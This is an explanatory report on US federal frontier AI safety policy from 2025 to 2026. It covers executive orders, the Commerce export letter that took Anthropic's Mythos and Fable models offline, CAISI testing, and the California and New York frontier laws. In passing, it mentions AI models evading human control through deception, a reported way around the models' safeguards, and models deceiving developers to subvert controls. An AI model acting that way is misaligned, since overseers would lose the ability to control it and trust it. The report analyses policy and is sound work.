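# US federal policy on frontier AI safety under a deregulatory agenda

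## Frontier AI risks and the federal government's means of acting on them

US federal policy on frontier AI safety is what the national government says and does about large-scale harm from the most capable AI systems. Since January 2025, President Donald Trump's administration has put innovation and competition with China ahead of regulation. It has still acted on the risks. In June 2026, a letter from the Commerce Department led one company to switch off its two strongest models worldwide. But most of the policy depends on presidential orders and the consent of the companies involved, and much of the debate is about what these can and cannot achieve.

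### Frontier models and the risks at issue

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes general-purpose models as able to perform a wide variety of tasks, so a model that drafts contracts may also write software or plan experiments. The frontier moves quickly. In July 2023, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) set the threshold at models more powerful overall than GPT-4 or Claude 2, which newer systems have long since overtaken. Only a few companies build frontier models. When Trump planned to sign an order on reviewing them in May 2026, the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026).

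Frontier risk is the risk of large-scale harm from frontier AI models, either because people misuse them or because people lose control of them. President Joe Biden's administration wrote three forms of this risk into a legal definition in Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The definition covers models that could help non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, enable serious cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception.

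The evidence is clearest for cyber risk. A model that finds software flaws can help defenders fix them or attackers exploit them. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) cite a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's model Mythos could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network with some reliability. The same attack would take people about 20 hours. Anthropic withheld the model from general release and gave it to selected organizations so they could prepare. OpenAI soon had a model with similar abilities.

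Making a biological weapon has required skills that few people have. The fear is that a capable model could give an amateur enough of them to make one.

Loss of control occurs when people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the narrower definition in the *International AI Safety Report*, under which systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". Evidence for this risk is much thinner than for cyberattacks. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds only weak plausibility for such scenarios, and treats that as a reason to keep monitoring the abilities that would make them possible. The *International AI Safety Report* calls the general problem an "evidence dilemma", because governments may entrench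 ineffective measures if they act early, or leave people exposed to severe harm if they wait for proof.

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) occurs when AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. It is "rapid" if each round comes faster than the last. Rapid RSI could contribute to loss of control because people would have less and less time to find the faults in each new system. The evidence on how much RSI is already happening is mixed.

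An incident in June 2026 illustrates how a frontier risk can reach the government. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to obtain a license before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, another American company had reportedly warned senior officials that researchers knew a way around the models' safeguards, which would give users access to hacking abilities that Anthropic had meant to block. Anthropic considered the weakness minor and common to other models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). An official cited in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said the government had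 first tried to persuade the company to pause the release and turned to the letter when that failed.

Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign staff from the license rule for Mythos 5. Four days later Anthropic announced that the government had relaxed the controls, and *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that Fable 5 was available again worldwide.

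### What each federal instrument can do

Lutnick used a trade power in this case, and it is not obvious what else he could have used, because no federal official has a general power to stop the release of an AI model. Just Security observes that without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may be limited to private, one-off directives like this one.

Congress could pass a statute requiring every developer to obtain a license, pass a test or publish a safety plan, with penalties for those that don't comply. The statute would stay in force when the presidency changes hands. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum from a legal research institute, concludes that a robust system for tracking and licensing frontier models would almost certainly need new legislation. Even with such legislation, courts would probably have to decide how far the First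 Amendment protects a model's code and output.

An executive order is a president's written directive, usually addressed to federal agencies. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a guide for members of Congress, explains that an order's legal authority must come from either Article II of the Constitution or power that Congress has delegated to the president. An order can therefore assign tasks to agencies, change what they buy and direct how they use their existing powers, but it cannot by itself create a general licensing regime for AI. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) predicts that courts would immediately block any attempt to do so without a plausible basis in statute.

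Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 sets up a voluntary review of frontier models. One clause disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", and Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) calls it the most important clause in the order. A later president can generally revoke an executive order by signing another.

The Defense Production Act is the existing law most often suggested as a source of presidential power over frontier AI. Congress passed it in 1950 so that the government could direct industry during the Korean War. Title I lets the president make companies give priority to defense contracts, Title III allows loans and grants for critical goods, and Title VII includes a power to gather information from industry. Ball and Frazier conclude that forcing a company to hand over a model for vetting does not fit neatly under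 any of these titles, but LawAI lists the Act among the most promising existing authorities. Asking companies for records is close to the ordinary use of Title VII, while holding a product back until officials have tested it is far from it. The Act also lapses unless Congress renews it. In December 2025, Congress extended most of its provisions by only eight months, to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*.

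Export controls are stronger, because they carry penalties and can take effect immediately. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can privately tell a company that it needs a license for a particular export. It has sent such "is-informed" letters fairly regularly to American chip companies with customers in China. The letter to Anthropic went much further, and Mayer Brown identifies two new steps in it. Commerce treated an AI model as a controlled item, whereas an earlier rule had covered only the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its output). It also treated remote use of a model over the internet as an export, although three of its published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, take the opposite view of cloud software. Congress was then considering a bill to grant power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the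 department lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the letter.

Whatever the courts decide about that, export law is poorly suited to safety because it governs access by foreigners. Americans lost Mythos and Fable only because Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones in time, and a company that could do so could have kept serving Americans. Export controls also don't cover internal deployment by a company's American staff, which is where any self-improvement would start.

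Testing AI models does not by itself give a federal agency the power to act on the results. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests models by agreement with companies. Under earlier agreements, Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to major new models before and after release, but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out other frontier developers. Ball and Frazier describe how a test result might still lead to federal action. CAISI would find that an upcoming model exposes critical systems to attack and tell the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. If that agency's director judged a significant incident imminent, federal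 money could go to states, hospitals or utilities to repair their defenses. Existing law covers every step after CAISI's finding, but the finding itself depends on the company's willingness to share the model early.

Procurement gives the government the leverage of a large customer. In a national security memorandum of 5 June 2026, summarized by the Congressional Research Service, Trump required that AI systems adopted by national security agencies be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Of the June 2026 measures, this requirement comes closest to a rule about loss of control, but it applies only to the government's own systems, so a company that does not want the business can ignore it. The government can also use its position as a customer to punish a company. In February 2026 the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) designated Anthropic a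 supply chain risk, and Just Security notes speculation that the export letter was part of the same dispute.

Voluntary commitments are the quickest instrument and can cover matters on which no agency has authority, such as how a company guards an unreleased model, but they last only as long as the companies want them to. In practice, the distinction between voluntary and compulsory has become less clear. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that Trump has built the "functional equivalent of a licensing regime" without authority from Congress. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right, also calls the result de facto licensing, and cites as evidence the Anthropic letter and the limits that OpenAI placed on a new model at the government's request. A company that has watched a competitor lose its products overnight has good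 reason to volunteer. The legal point about executive orders still holds, but officials can get something like licensing case by case, without published criteria, for as long as companies prefer cooperation to a lawsuit.

Federal law can preempt, or override, state law on the same matter. Congress can preempt some state AI laws by statute, whether or not it replaces them with federal rules. The president generally cannot preempt them alone, as LawAI explains in a commentary on an executive order about those laws.

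### From the 2023 commitments to CAISI

Federal policy on frontier models began with voluntary commitments that the Biden administration negotiated and seven companies accepted in July 2023. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), a notice from a privacy advocacy group, names the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House text has eight items. The companies agreed to "red-team" their models, or attack them to find dangerous behavior, with tests covering biological risks, cyber risks and a model's ability to copy itself. They also agreed to share information about risks with one another and with governments, protect unreleased weights from theft, and publish reports on what each major new model could do.

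The companies meant these promises to hold until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The Associated Press' *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023) pointed out that the text did not specify who would audit the systems or hold the companies to account. The companies have kept the promises unevenly.

In Executive Order 14110, issued on 30 October 2023, President Biden invoked the Defense Production Act and told the Commerce Department to require reports from any company developing a potential "dual-use foundation model". The order used this term for a broadly capable model that could pose a serious risk to security or public health. Companies had to describe their training plans, say who held the model weights and how the weights were protected, and share the results of red-team tests, including tests for self-replication.

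Until Commerce worked out better criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, meaning individual arithmetic steps across the whole training run. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second had to report those too. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would reach the main threshold in a million seconds, or just under twelve days. These requirements did not give the government a veto, so a company that filed its reports could train and release what it liked.

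The testing itself stayed voluntary. In the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), Biden made the AI Safety Institute, a unit of NIST, the main point of contact for developers and put it in charge of unclassified testing before release. The memorandum lists the risks to assess as cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons, "system autonomy" and others as appropriate.

Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. It was one of 78 items in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), whose preamble attacks diversity programs, border policy and "climate extremism" but does not mention AI. Trump gave his reasons three days later in Executive Order 14179, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which made it national policy "to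 sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. He gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. He also told them to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and have the agencies suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. The order has no provision on testing models or on catastrophic risk.

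In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* includes his complaint that "censorship and regulations" had long been justified in the name of national security. CAISI would still be industry's main contact in government and test models by voluntary agreement. Its new duties were to assess foreign AI systems, including for hidden backdoors, and to oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. According to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favors AI safeguards, welcomed the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission.

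That is a fair reading for cyber and biological risks, but it is harder to sustain for loss of control. The Commerce Department statement directs CAISI to "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", which is the list from Biden's memorandum without system autonomy. The words "such as" leave room for other risks, but "demonstrable" narrows it again, because nobody can yet demonstrate loss of control at scale, unlike cyber and biological risks. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* reports that South Korea's AI safety institute has loss of control within its mandate, while CAISI concentrates on CBRN weapons and cybersecurity.

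## What the federal policy documents say and leave out, July 2025 to March 2026

The Trump administration set out its AI policy in three documents over eight months. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave federal agencies many tasks. In December, Executive Order 14365 directed several of those agencies to act against state AI laws, and in March 2026 the National Policy Framework asked Congress to legislate. None of the three imposes a safety duty on companies that build frontier models. The Action Plan discusses dangerous capabilities at some length, but the Framework gives them only one sentence.

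### The AI Action Plan

The White House released its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, counts more than 90 policy goals in it, grouped under innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Most concern permits, electricity, chips, job training and exports. *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, a briefing from the law firm Steptoe, points out that the phrase "AI safety" does not appear in the plan. Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris earlier that year that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and the administration has avoided the term since. The plan still covers much of the subject under other names. In the introduction, for example, the White House (2025) commits the government to "monitor for emerging and unforeseen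 risks from AI".

The proposal closest to addressing loss of control is a research program in the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan acknowledges that technologists often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. It recommends that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm, work with CAISI and the National Science Foundation on interpretability, control and robustness. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing for a hearing, explains these terms as understanding how AI systems work, keeping them under human control, and making them withstand attacks from adversaries. The White House plan's stated reason for the research is that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defense and other work where lives are at stake. That concern is narrower than the worry about a system nobody can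 shut down, but the same research would help with both.

The recommendation for an interpretability program has no budget or deadline. By January 2026, the House committee had reported funding of up to $100 million for remotely operated laboratories and $75 million for open scientific models under the same part of the plan, but its account of that part mentions no launch of the interpretability program.

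The plan gives testing more space and makes CAISI the lead agency for evaluating frontier systems for national security risks, including cyberattacks and CBRN weapons. The officials reason that foreign adversaries will soon have whatever dangerous capabilities American models have today. They also want agencies to recruit leading AI researchers so that the government can keep up. But testing still depends on developers' consent, and CAISI cannot issue regulations, although Steptoe thinks its findings could prompt another agency to do so. The plan hints at this by suggesting that regulators explore "over time" how to use evaluations when they apply existing law.

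The plan also calls for agencies to add AI to their playbooks for cyber incidents, and for the Department of Homeland Security to set up a center for sharing information about AI threats with operators of critical infrastructure. These measures would help the government respond to incidents it knows about, but companies don't have to report incidents to it.

Biosecurity is the only safety subject on which the officials call for mandatory rules. Someone who wants to make a pathogen from scratch usually needs to order pieces of its genetic material, and a supplier that screens its orders can catch the attempt. The White House recommends that every institution with federal research funding use only suppliers that screen sequences and verify customers, and it asks for enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". Steptoe lists open questions, such as how the rule would treat foreign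 suppliers and whether it would cover an institution's privately funded work. Even if those questions were resolved, the requirement would apply to laboratories, and only after agencies had put it into force.

The Action Plan binds no AI developer. It says explicitly that the decision to release a model openly, with weights anyone can download and modify, is "fundamentally up to the developer".

### The order against state AI laws

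On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The order makes three complaints about state laws. It says that fifty sets of rules are hard to comply with, especially for start-ups; that some laws push "ideological bias" into models, with a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination as its example; and that some laws reach beyond the state's borders. It does not mention catastrophic risk, either as something states might reasonably guard against or as something the federal government would handle instead.

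The order gave the attorney general 30 days to form an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. The task force can argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, is preempted by existing federal regulations, or is otherwise unlawful. A state can keep enforcing its law during a lawsuit unless a court blocks it.

The order also puts financial pressure on states. It told the Commerce Department to publish, within 90 days, a list of "onerous" state laws that conflict with federal policy. States on the list would lose their remaining money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program for purposes other than building networks. Other agencies must consider attaching similar conditions to their discretionary grants. A state that already had an offending law could keep it and still qualify if it signed a binding agreement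 not to enforce the law while the grant lasted.

Two of the order's clauses bear directly on frontier safety. Commerce's list must at a minimum identify laws that may compel developers "to disclose or report information" in violation of the Constitution, which made transparency laws obvious candidates. Trump also told the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to open a proceeding, once the list was out, on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. This is the closest any of the three documents comes to a federal transparency requirement, but Trump asked only for a decision on whether to have a standard and did not say what companies would have to disclose.

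Finally, he asked two advisers to draft a recommendation to Congress for a uniform national policy. He told them not to propose preempting state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure or a state's own use of AI. He did not list catastrophic risk among these exemptions, though he allowed for "other topics" to be added.

### The National Policy Framework

The advisers' recommendation became the National Policy Framework of 20 March 2026. Crossan, Franco and Serafino (2026), in *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, describe it as nonbinding. *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that earlier White House documents on AI had mostly laid out strategy, whereas this one explicitly calls on Congress to act. Kraus (2026), in *White House AI Framework Proposes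 Industry-Friendly Legislation*, counts a little over 30 recommendations on the framework's three pages, excluding the title page.

Part I, on children, contains the firmest duties for companies. The White House (2026) asks Congress to require age checks on AI services that minors are likely to use, along with features that reduce the risk of sexual exploitation and self-harm.

The Framework's one sentence on frontier models appears in Part II, which is about communities, alongside subjects such as household electricity bills, permits for power plants, scams against the elderly and grants for small businesses. It says Congress should ensure that the appropriate national security agencies "possess sufficient technical capacity to understand frontier AI model capabilities" and any related security considerations. The agencies should also "establish plans to mitigate potential concerns", partly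 by consulting the developers.

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, later explained that the administration wants these agencies to have the expertise to evaluate models, according to Kraus. That is a useful aim, because an agency without such expertise could do little with stronger powers. Still, the sentence requires nothing of developers beyond, at most, taking part in consultations. Kraus finds it unclear which agencies the White House means and which dangers it takes most seriously. It is unclear even whether CAISI belongs to what the White House calls "the national security enterprise".

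In Part III, on intellectual property, the White House leaves the courts to decide whether companies may train models on copyrighted works. In Part IV, on free speech, it says Congress should stop the government from pressing AI companies to change content for partisan reasons, and should let citizens seek redress when agencies try to censor expression on AI platforms. Kraus notes that if "censor" is read broadly, this could hamper even good-faith efforts to keep models from assisting with cyberattacks. Part VI covers job training and labor market research.

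Parts V and VII matter most for frontier safety because together they would leave very little room for anyone to regulate how companies develop AI. In Part V, the White House tells Congress not to create "any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI" and to rely on existing regulators and industry-led standards. Existing regulators oversee particular uses, as the Food and Drug Administration does with medical products. A general-purpose model still in training has no particular use yet, so it would usually fall outside their authority. Part VII says states should not regulate AI development either, because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon with key foreign policy and national security ...".

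That last phrase implies a reasonable argument that if a model can threaten national security, the federal government should set the rules instead of California. But the argument supports replacing state rules with federal ones, and the Framework contains no federal rules on this subject.

Under Part VII, states also should not unduly burden the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it, or penalize developers when a third party uses a model to break the law. The limit on penalties bears directly on frontier risk, since most cyber and biological scenarios begin with misuse by a third party. The White House would let states keep their zoning powers, rules on their own use of AI, and laws "of general applicability", such as those against fraud. Kraus points out that this last phrase is ambiguous, because lawyers often use it for laws that do not single out a particular field. On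 that reading, the phrase would not protect a state law written specifically for AI.

### What is missing

The Framework makes no recommendations on testing frontier models before release, publishing safety plans, reporting incidents, or protecting employees who warn of danger. It does not address loss of control or self-improvement. It also does not name cyberattacks or biological weapons, so anything the White House wanted Congress to do about them would have to come under the sentence on national security agencies.

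Some of these gaps are less significant than they appear. The Framework is a request for legislation, and CAISI can already test models by agreement without new legislation, so the omission of testing does not indicate a decision to stop it. The Action Plan had already given agencies their tasks on cyber and biological risk, and nothing in the Framework withdraws them.

That defense does not work for incident reporting or whistleblower protection, because a general duty to report and a new protection for employees both require a statute. If the administration had wanted Congress to pass either, the Framework was the natural place to ask for it.

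The Action Plan mentions loss of control only as a research topic, and none of the three documents mentions self-improvement. The Action Plan discusses at some length AI that forms hypotheses and designs experiments, and elsewhere calls for investment in new approaches to AI itself. It does not consider what happens when AI designs experiments on AI.

### What California and New York require

While the White House was preparing these documents, two states wrote most of the missing duties into law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It was the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and Newsom presented it as a blueprint for other states in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework.

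California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's revoked order, and counts any computing the developer later uses to modify the model. Its strictest requirements apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition therefore includes loss of control, which the Framework never mentions.

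A large developer must publish a safety plan and follow it. The plan must describe how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does in response, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. When the company releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results.

The safety plan must also cover risks from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of these risks. The definition of catastrophic risk does not include self-improvement, but self-improvement would happen through internal use, so these summaries are the most likely way for a government to learn about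 it.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the incidents the law lists involve actual harm, but one requires only that a model deceive its developer to subvert controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law also forbids companies to retaliate against employees who disclose a serious danger, but it protects only those whose job is to assess or manage critical safety incidents. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous channel for raising concerns.

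SB 53's rules are modest. Under the law, California does not require any particular test, does not approve models and cannot stop a release, and companies set their own danger thresholds. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of the revenue at which a company counts as large. The public sees only part of what companies report, since incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. But a company can no longer quietly drop its plan, as it could a voluntary promise. If it materially changes the plan, it must publish the new version with its reasons within 30 days, and the state attorney general can sue if it breaks the plan.

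Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of New York's frontier AI law in December 2025, eight days after Trump's order, on condition that legislators amend it. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that most amendments brought the law into line with California's. Hochul signed them on 27 March 2026, a week after the White House asked Congress to preempt such laws.

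The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same thresholds and definition of catastrophic risk as California's law, and nearly the same publication duties. It is stricter in some respects. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and a repeated violation can cost $3 million. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which will administer the law, and share the office's costs. The Act is weaker in other respects. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version lacks the whistleblower protection and third-party audits included in earlier drafts.

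The table compares the federal documents with the two state laws.

| | AI Action Plan (July 2025) | Order 14365 (December 2025) | National Policy Framework (March 2026) | SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addressed to | Federal agencies | Federal agencies | Congress | Frontier developers |
| Testing | Voluntary, through CAISI | Nothing | Agencies should be able to understand frontier models | Developers publish summaries of their own risk assessments |
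| Transparency | No duty on developers | FCC to consider a reporting and disclosure standard | Nothing | Large developers must publish safety plans and follow them |
| Incident reporting | Government response only | Possibly within the FCC standard | Nothing | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York |
| Whistleblower protection | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | California only |
| Loss of control | Research on AI control | Nothing | Nothing | Part of the definition of catastrophic risk |
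| Self-improvement | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Not named, but large developers report on risks from internal use |
| State AI laws | Limit some federal funding | Lawsuits and funding conditions | Preempt "undue burdens" and any regulation of development | Both let some federal standards replace state incident reporting |

If Congress enacted the Framework as written, it would probably remove many of the duties in the right-hand column without replacing them. Kraus thinks SB 53's safety plans are more at risk than its incident reporting, because the plans deal with how companies develop models, while incident reporting also covers models already in use. By the same reasoning, the internal-use summaries would be vulnerable, since a company's internal use of a frontier model is often part of developing the next one. It is less clear whether the whistleblower rules would survive. They are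 employment law, which states normally control, but they apply only to frontier developers and so might not count as laws of general applicability.

Under both state laws, officials may accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of the state's own if it is at least as strict. California's legislators evidently shared some of the White House's dislike of a patchwork of rules. Their law preempts any rules on frontier developers' catastrophic risks that the state's cities and counties had adopted since the start of 2025.

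### The fight over preemption

The administration's allies in Congress first tried to block state AI laws without offering any federal rules in their place. In the spring and summer of 2025, Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into their budget bill. A later version would have made states choose between enforcing their AI laws and receiving money from the $42 billion BEAD program. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) reported that Kratsios and David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, supported the moratorium and that it was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta.

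Opponents of the moratorium included 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Senator Ted Cruz, who led the push for the moratorium in the Senate, negotiated a compromise with a Republican critic, Marsha Blackburn, that would have shortened it to five years and exempted certain laws. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* reports that the deal collapsed during the final voting session. Blackburn then joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in proposing to strike the whole provision, and early on 1 July the Senate did so by 99 votes to 1.

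Preemption had better prospects than the margin of the Senate vote suggests. The senators rejected one version of it, a long ban on state rules with no federal rules to replace them. Cantwell said afterwards that the vote would allow Congress to work on a national framework. When the White House published one in 2026, she said it "identifies key areas to address", and Cruz supported it.

Within weeks, the White House used the Action Plan to tell agencies with AI-related programs to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding money, while promising not to interfere with "prudent" state laws. Supporters of preemption in Congress tried again later in 2025 through the annual defense authorization bill, but that attempt also failed, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House releases AI policy framework focused on state regulations, power generation* (2026). Trump's December order then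 introduced the litigation task force and stricter funding conditions.

The first real test was Colorado's AI Act, which dealt with discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending and had little to do with frontier risk. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over it. Governor Jared Polis signed a milder replacement on 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It is hard to tell how much the lawsuits contributed, because Kraus had already judged in April that Colorado was likely to amend the law. But if a state gives up its law for fear of a lawsuit, the law is gone just as it would be after a defeat in court.

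On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement, under which federal law would implicitly preempt a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. EPIC responded that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. Even if the commission is right, its theory would not clearly apply to SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Trump had asked it to deal with laws that make models alter truthful outputs, and the California and New York laws regulate what companies disclose about their models, not what the models output.

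Congress has moved from debating whether to preempt state AI laws to debating which ones to preempt and in exchange for what. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June on a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The draft would preempt state laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan later introduced the FRONTIER Act, and in November Trahan proposed changing its preemption clause to a federal minimum standard, so that states could keep stricter laws.

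Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks a federal standard could emerge. As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed a preemption statute. SB 53 remains in force, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January.

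## What the government did about frontier models from May to December 2026

While Congress and the states argued about preemption, the Trump administration began to intervene in how companies release frontier models. In March it had asked Congress to do little more about these models than make sure that agencies understood them. By the end of June, President Trump had ordered a system for reviewing the strongest models before release, and the Commerce Department had caused one company to withdraw two models for more than two weeks. In the fall the administration returned to voluntary promises from companies, and in December it got the companies to add dates to those promises.

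The most likely reason for the change is AI's progress in hacking. Anthropic had considered its Mythos model too good at hacking to release widely. Officials who avoided the phrase "AI safety" could still treat such a model as a national security problem.

### Testing agreements and a withdrawn order

On 5 May, CAISI made new agreements with AI developers to test their models. Like the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, these are voluntary. Officials get early access to a model, but the company still decides whether to release it.

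The White House was also preparing an executive order on reviewing frontier models before release, but withdrew it on 21 May. Trump signed a new version on 2 June that shortened the review period from 90 days to 30. Companies now release major models every few months, so a 90-day review could have taken up much of the time before a competitor caught up. A 30-day review takes up less of that time, but gives testers a third as long to find abilities the developer may have missed.

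Some of the president's allies were campaigning against any regulation. David Sacks, who had been the White House's AI czar, wrote on X in late May that "unnecessary regulation is the biggest threat to innovation in America", according to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster. Sacks was complaining about state legislatures and "woke" politicians in Washington, not about a review of frontier models. But anyone who accepts his argument will want such a review to be short and voluntary, and the order Trump signed makes it both.

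### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. In its opening lines, he credits America's lead in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", but concedes that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations".

Much of the order is about defending computer networks. Section 2 gave the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 30 days to issue binding directives on protecting civilian federal systems. CISA also had to help states, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain defensive tools, including frontier models where appropriate. The Treasury had to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators, who would join voluntarily. Its job is to coordinate the search for software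 flaws, confirm which are real and decide which to patch first, work that is needed if AI can find flaws faster than people can fix them.

The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in the next year's budget, and that the order relies on existing funds. It also warns that a federal store of model details and unpatched flaws would attract attackers.

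Section 3, which covers the models themselves, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a three-stage process.

The agencies first build a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures how good a model is at cyber operations, and then set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". There are sensible reasons to classify the benchmark. A public one could show attackers which abilities the government worries about most, and developers could tune their models to score just below the threshold. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether the threshold is sensible, and a developer learns how its model did only if officials share their assessment.

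The director of the NSA, the government's codebreaking and electronic surveillance agency, decides which models pass the threshold. The director must first consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Department of War. The director doesn't have to consult CAISI or its parent agency, NIST, although the agencies must consult the Commerce Department, through NIST, on the process as a whole. Less than a year earlier, the AI Action Plan had made CAISI the lead agency for evaluating frontier systems, and had included biological and chemical weapons among the risks to evaluate. Under section 3, only cyber capabilities count, so the NSA would have no basis for designating a model that could coach an amateur through making a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking.

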